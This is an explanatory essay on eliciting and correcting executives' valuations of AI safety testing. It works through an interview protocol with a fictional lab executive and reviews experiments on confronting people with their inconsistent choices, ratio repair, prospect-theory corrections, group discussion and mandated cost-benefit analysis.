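### A protocol for one decision

The steps below apply this idea to the release example, using invented answers from a fictional lab executive named Vera.

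1. Fix the decision and the payer. Vera must release a model next month or withhold it for good. Her company pays for the test and counts only its own gains and losses. The test takes two weeks, which would cost the company $20 million, but the interviewer doesn't mention this figure because it could influence her prices.
2. Ask for the prior. Vera puts the chance of a flaw that helps hackers at 8% and the chance of any other dangerous flaw at 2%. Asked separately how likely the model is to be sound, she says 90%, so her answers add up.
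3. Ask how accurate the test is. Vera believes that it catches every hacking flaw, misses every other kind, and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models.
4. Ask for the payoffs. A sound model would gain $100 million and a flawed one would lose $400 million. Vera would be equally willing to release or withhold if the chance of a flaw were 20%. That is the break-even point for average payoffs, so she shows no extra caution.
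5. Calculate the value these answers imply, and keep it from her for now. In millions of dollars, it is

$$0.08 \times 400 - 0.09 \times 100 = 23.$$

6. Ask three times what the test is worth, in random order and on different days. Each time, Vera sees the same fact sheet: out of 1,000 models like this one, the test would raise an alarm on 80 flawed and 90 sound models, and pass 20 flawed and 810 sound ones. Only the headline changes.
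7. Show her the three prices next to the calculated value and ask about the differences.
8. Let her change any price, belief or payoff, or nothing at all, and write down her reasons.

| Headline | First price ($ million) | Revised price ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty: "You will never release a model with a hacking flaw." | 45 | 30 |
| Information: "An alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 47%. A clean result lowers it to 2.4%." | 15 | 26 |
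| Payoff: "In 1,000 cases, you avoid 80 losses of $400 million and miss 90 gains of $100 million." | 28 | 26 |

Vera says she forgot about the other flaws when she answered 45, and was thinking only of a clean result when she answered 15. Her answer of 28 included a benefit the interviewer had left out, which is that a record of testing would lower the company's insurance premium. She thinks this is worth $3 million. The test brings that benefit however it is described, so the calculated value rises to 26. She accepts this figure for two of the descriptions but wants to keep $30 million for the promise about hacking. She can't say what the extra $4 million is for, and the interviewer records the disagreement as unresolved.

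Before the interview, the company would have run the $20 million test if the safety team had used the certainty or payoff headline, but not if it had used the information headline. Now all three prices are above the cost. The remaining gap between them would change the decision only if the test cost between $26 million and $30 million.

The protocol would probably take two or three hours of an executive's time and about a day of an analyst's. It can't stop Vera from lying consistently, and it can't detect a mistaken belief that affects every answer. For example, if the true chance of a hacking flaw is 1% instead of 8%, an alarm leaves only a 9% chance of any flaw, so Vera should release anyway and the result is worth nothing.

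### What people do when they see their contradictions

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck tested confrontation on 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first decided whether to let a rule choose between lotteries for them. Six of the rules were axioms, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you get A over C", and people accepted these about 85% of the time. They then made 33 lottery choices designed to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Of those who had accepted the independence axiom, which the certainty effect violates, 75% broke it.

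Participants then saw each contradiction on a screen, with the rule beside the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither, and any of these decisions could determine what they earned. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and kept the contradiction in 37%, as Vera did with her $30 million.

Wanting to be consistent didn't make people measurably more consistent until they saw their contradictions. People who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, and the difference could be due to chance. A lab therefore can't rely on executives' promises to value safety work consistently, even if they are sincere.

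The other main experiment is closer to the protocol because it compares descriptions. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. The same investments appeared in several formats, such as two gambles in a row or a single gamble with the overall odds. When a student's choices differed between two formats, the researchers showed both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in each. Students could then change either choice, both or neither.

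Two to four weeks later, 237 students repeated the whole procedure. At the start, they contradicted themselves in 22.4% of the cases where a change of format made this possible, compared with 8.4% by the end of the second session. Circular preferences fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that random error in the students' choices fell by 70%, while their average caution showed no clear change. If that holds for executives, confrontation would make individual prices more reliable without pushing them all up or down. But the lower figures were measured after a second round of confrontation, so they don't show whether the effect of the first round lasted.

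### Judgment or compliance

People who revise an answer may have noticed a mistake, or may just want to please the researcher. Benjamin and colleagues accept that every procedure of this kind creates some pressure to comply. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes existing approaches as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching".

Both experiments included checks. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered people the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who chose A over B and B over C. Participants accepted these opposite rules only 11% of the time, and those who did were much more likely to drop them later than a real axiom. So people weren't agreeing to every rule they were shown. Benjamin and colleagues also showed students pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of those, compared with 46.0% of the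 inconsistent pairs.

That comparison rules out the possibility that students changed answers whenever someone asked about them. It doesn't rule out a wish to look consistent, because students whose answers were already consistent had no reason to feel embarrassed. The one principle that students kept breaking provides better evidence. Many chose differently depending on whether the screen also showed events that could have happened but hadn't, and confronting them didn't make this less common. Students who were only trying to please the researchers would presumably have changed those answers too.

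An older experiment suggests that whether people revise their choices depends on the arguments they are given. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students written arguments for and against the independence axiom, and most of those who had broken it continued to do so. Nielsen and Rehbeck explained to participants how their choices broke the rule, but gave them no argument for breaking it. Some of the 47% who changed their choices might have kept them if they had read such an argument.

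In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with lower scores on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. They may have had more careless mistakes to correct or been quicker to defer. Executives may comply more or less than students, since they have little reason to fear an interviewer but may care a lot about looking consistent if the board will read the record.

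An interviewer can add three checks to the protocol. Before Vera revises anything, she should read a case for keeping her answers as well as a case for changing them. The interviewer should also show her two prices that ought to differ. For example, excluding the insurance, the test is worth $23 million on the original model but only $6.5 million after a filter has halved both kinds of flaw. If she makes those prices equal too, she is probably just going along with the interviewer. A colleague should ask her again in different words a month later to see whether the revised prices last.

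### Repairing ratios by calculation

An analyst can also remove contradictions without asking the respondent anything. In Sempere's first exercise, Misha Yagudin's ratios of 2, 100 and 2 made document M worth 400 times as much as J, but his direct answer was 33. *Least squares* finds the consistent set of ratios closest to all four answers. It uses logarithms, so that an answer twice too high counts as the same size of error as one half too low. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the logarithms of the three repaired ratios, the method makes this sum as small as possible:

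$$(a-\ln 2)^2+(b-\ln 100)^2+(c-\ln 2)^2+(a+b+c-\ln 33)^2.$$

The chain and the direct answer differ by a factor of about 12. The solution divides this gap equally among the four answers, so each moves by a factor of about 1.87. The ratios of 2, 100 and 2 fall to 1.07, 53.6 and 1.07, and the direct answer rises from 33 to 62.

Another simple repair is to take the geometric mean of the two routes from M to J, which gives about 115. Both methods average 400 and 33 on a logarithmic scale, but with different weights:

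$$400^{1/4}\times 33^{3/4}\approx 62 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 400^{1/2}\times 33^{1/2}\approx 115.$$

Least squares with equal weights treats all answers as equally reliable. The chain combines three answers, so if their errors are independent, it has three times the variance of the direct answer and gets a third of the direct answer's weight. The geometric mean treats the chain as being as reliable as the direct answer. That would be right if comparing M with J directly were so much harder than comparing neighbors that the direct answer had three times the variance of each step. This is plausible for documents that differ so much in value, but the four numbers aren't enough to test it.

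Both methods assume that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. If Yagudin instead exaggerates every ratio by the same factor, his chain contains that factor three times and his direct answer contains it once. The factor must then be about 3.5, and M is worth only 9.5 times as much as J, which is lower than any average of 33 and 400. This explanation also makes M worth less than L. Yagudin might well reject that, so the analyst needs to ask him.

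The repair can change a decision without anyone reconsidering it. Suppose M and L were projects and M cost 1.5 times as much as L. M would be better value by Yagudin's answer that it is worth twice as much as L, but L would be better value by the repaired ratio of 1.07. An analyst should therefore treat the repaired numbers as suggestions and ask Yagudin about them.

The calculation takes minutes and needs only a spreadsheet. It requires more answers than the minimum, since a single chain of ratios can't contain a contradiction. It also doesn't address coherent arbitrariness. When several people answer, their ratios can be combined by taking geometric means, which are consistent if each person's ratios are. Medians are not always consistent, even then.

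### Correcting for probability weighting and loss aversion

Least squares detects only disagreement between answers. In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a way to correct a single answer. They used expected utility as the guide to what people should do, but prospect theory to describe how people answer questions. An analyst can then work backward from an answer to the utility that would have produced it.

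Suppose another invented executive says that releasing and withholding would be equally good if the chance of a flaw were only 4%. On a scale where the gain of $100 million counts as 100, the standard formula gives the loss a weight of (0.96/0.04) × 100 = 2,400. Bleichrodt and co-authors would instead assume that the executive sees withholding as the starting point, gives extra weight to the small chance of a loss, and also feels losses λ times as strongly as gains. If *L* is the size of the loss without these distortions,

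$$w^{+}(0.96)\times 100=\lambda\, w^{-}(0.04)\times L.$$

Tversky and Kahneman's curves give weights of 0.815 for the gain and 0.097 for the loss, and their median λ was 2.25, so *L* is about 370. For an executive who shares Vera's beliefs about the model and the test, the correction lowers the test's value from 33 to 21. In Bleichrodt and co-authors' experiment, corrections of this kind removed the gap between utilities measured with probability equivalents and those measured with certainty equivalents.

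The objection is that the correction assumes the theory it uses. Vera gave 20% as her break-even point because she compared average payoffs, so her answer contains no distortion. The same formula nevertheless reduces her loss from 400 to

$$\frac{0.607\times 100}{2.25\times 0.257}\approx 105.$$

With that figure, she should release the model even after an alarm, so the test is worthless. The formula treats her as a fearful person who would have named a much lower break-even point if the loss had really been four times as bad as the gain, and nothing in her answer shows that this is wrong.

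If two methods agree across a group, that is some evidence that the correction is right on average, but not that it is right for one executive. The weights and the 2.25 come from graduate students comparing small gambles. The correction also assumes that the extra caution is a mistake, which Buchak would dispute.

Bleichrodt and co-authors recommended the correction for situations where an interactive session to correct the biases isn't possible. It takes almost no effort with published figures. Estimating an executive's own weights would be safer, but it takes many more questions. Even then, the correction applies only to the utilities, so it doesn't fix a mistaken prior or catch rate.

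### Discussion in a group

Discussion works well when people can prove each other wrong. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) reviews an experiment that used a puzzle about Linda, whose description makes her sound like a feminist. Many people judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When people answered alone, 58% made this error, and a small payment for a correct answer lowered the rate to 33%. The rate was 34% among people who could consult in pairs and 17% among those who could consult in groups of three.

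One member who sees the logic can explain it to the rest. A member who notices a contradiction between ratios should be able to do the same, because anyone can check that 2 × 100 × 2 isn't 33. But no one can prove that a test is worth $26 million, so agreement about a price, like the convergence in Sempere's discussion of grants, is much weaker evidence that the price is right.

For safety research, a group should probably discuss the inputs before the prices. An engineer may know that the test misses flaws unlike the ones its designers planted, and a lawyer may know what a lawsuit would cost. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that people write down their own reasoning before learning what others think, but say organizations would still need to test this. After the discussion, a lab could have everyone answer alone again.

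A one-hour discussion among six people takes six hours of staff time, and executives' time is the hardest to get. Discussion doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. It can also add a new error, since the others may agree with a price because the head of the company named it first.

### Required cost-benefit analysis

Supporters of required cost-benefit analysis argue that it protects officials' decisions from errors of judgment. Chen and Libgober (2022), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, tested this claim on samples of the American public, not on officials. Some participants did a short cost-benefit calculation before choosing a policy, some wrote a few sentences explaining their view, some did both and some did neither. For a proposed highway, those doing the calculation put a dollar value on saving half an hour on one trip, multiplied it by 10 billion trips and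 subtracted the $15 billion cost. They were free to ignore the result.

One experiment used a disease problem like the one Banuri and colleagues gave to development staff. Describing the outcomes as deaths instead of lives saved changed the share of people choosing the risky program by 27 percentage points with neither procedure and 13 points with both. The calculation alone hardly reduced the effect.

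A second experiment asked about a crop insurance program that would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs. Without any procedure, support was 5 points lower for the 2,500-job program, a difference that could easily be chance. With both procedures, support was about 11 points higher for the 2,500-job program, and writing reasons seemed to help more than calculating. In a third experiment, people favored the highway more if their own political party had proposed it. The calculation reduced this gap from about 30 points to 19, but writing reasons did not reduce it. An executive might similarly judge a test by whether the safety team or the product team proposed it, and a calculation could help.

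Many participants got the arithmetic wrong. Those whose figures made no sense still became less sensitive to the wording and to the party, perhaps because any calculation draws attention to outcomes. But only people who calculated correctly became more sensitive to the number of jobs. Chen and Libgober regard these comparisons as suggestive because the groups were small. The comparisons are still a reason to have someone check the arithmetic in AI safety, where dangers can differ by factors of thousands.

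A full analysis by a government agency easily costs millions of dollars, according to Chen and Libgober, and it may delay the decision. Such an analysis can also spread an error in its inputs. For example, an analyst might ask what it is worth to remove the last five percentage points of a risk and get an answer inflated by the certainty effect. If the analyst then applies that price per point to every other reduction, the valuations will be consistent but too high. Toma and Bell's decision aids cost much less, but they only partly correct scope insensitivity.

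### Remedies for the inputs

Because all these procedures depend on their inputs, an interviewer also needs ways to get better probabilities. Roy-Stang and Davies went through the research on about twenty biases that could affect AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers, looking for remedies. Several would fit into the protocol:

- Graphs help people give proper weight to how common something is, as does drawing samples from the possible outcomes. Vera could draw simulated models from a set of 1,000 and see how many alarms are false.
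- Warning people about anchors, the starting numbers that influence an estimate, doesn't work. Asking them to list reasons why the number is irrelevant did work in an experiment. If the safety team has already told Vera that the test costs $20 million, she could do this before naming a price.
- Feedback on past estimates reduces overconfidence, but people who had this training were still far from accurate about how much they knew.
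- A written record of the reasons for a prediction makes people less likely to believe afterward that they knew the outcome all along. The last step of the protocol creates such a record.

Roy-Stang and Davies found no remedy for framing effects. That seems too pessimistic, since Chen and Libgober roughly halved one such effect, and Benjamin and colleagues' students removed most of the contradictions between formats. Roy-Stang and Davies recommend that AI organizations require risk-benefit estimates to address scope insensitivity, which fits the crop insurance result as long as the estimates are correct. Most experiments they review involved students or the general public, and they call for trials inside AI companies and government agencies.

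### How much procedure a decision deserves

A procedure, like a safety test, is valuable because it might change what someone does. If Vera had priced the test only from the information headline, she would have turned down a $20 million test worth $26 million, and lost $6 million. If each headline was equally likely to appear in the safety team's proposal, the expected loss was $2 million. Avoiding that expected loss justifies a few hours of interviews, but not a formal analysis costing several million dollars. For a rule that would cost an industry $1 billion, the same analysis would pay for itself if it had even a 1% chance of preventing a mistake that wasted the whole amount.
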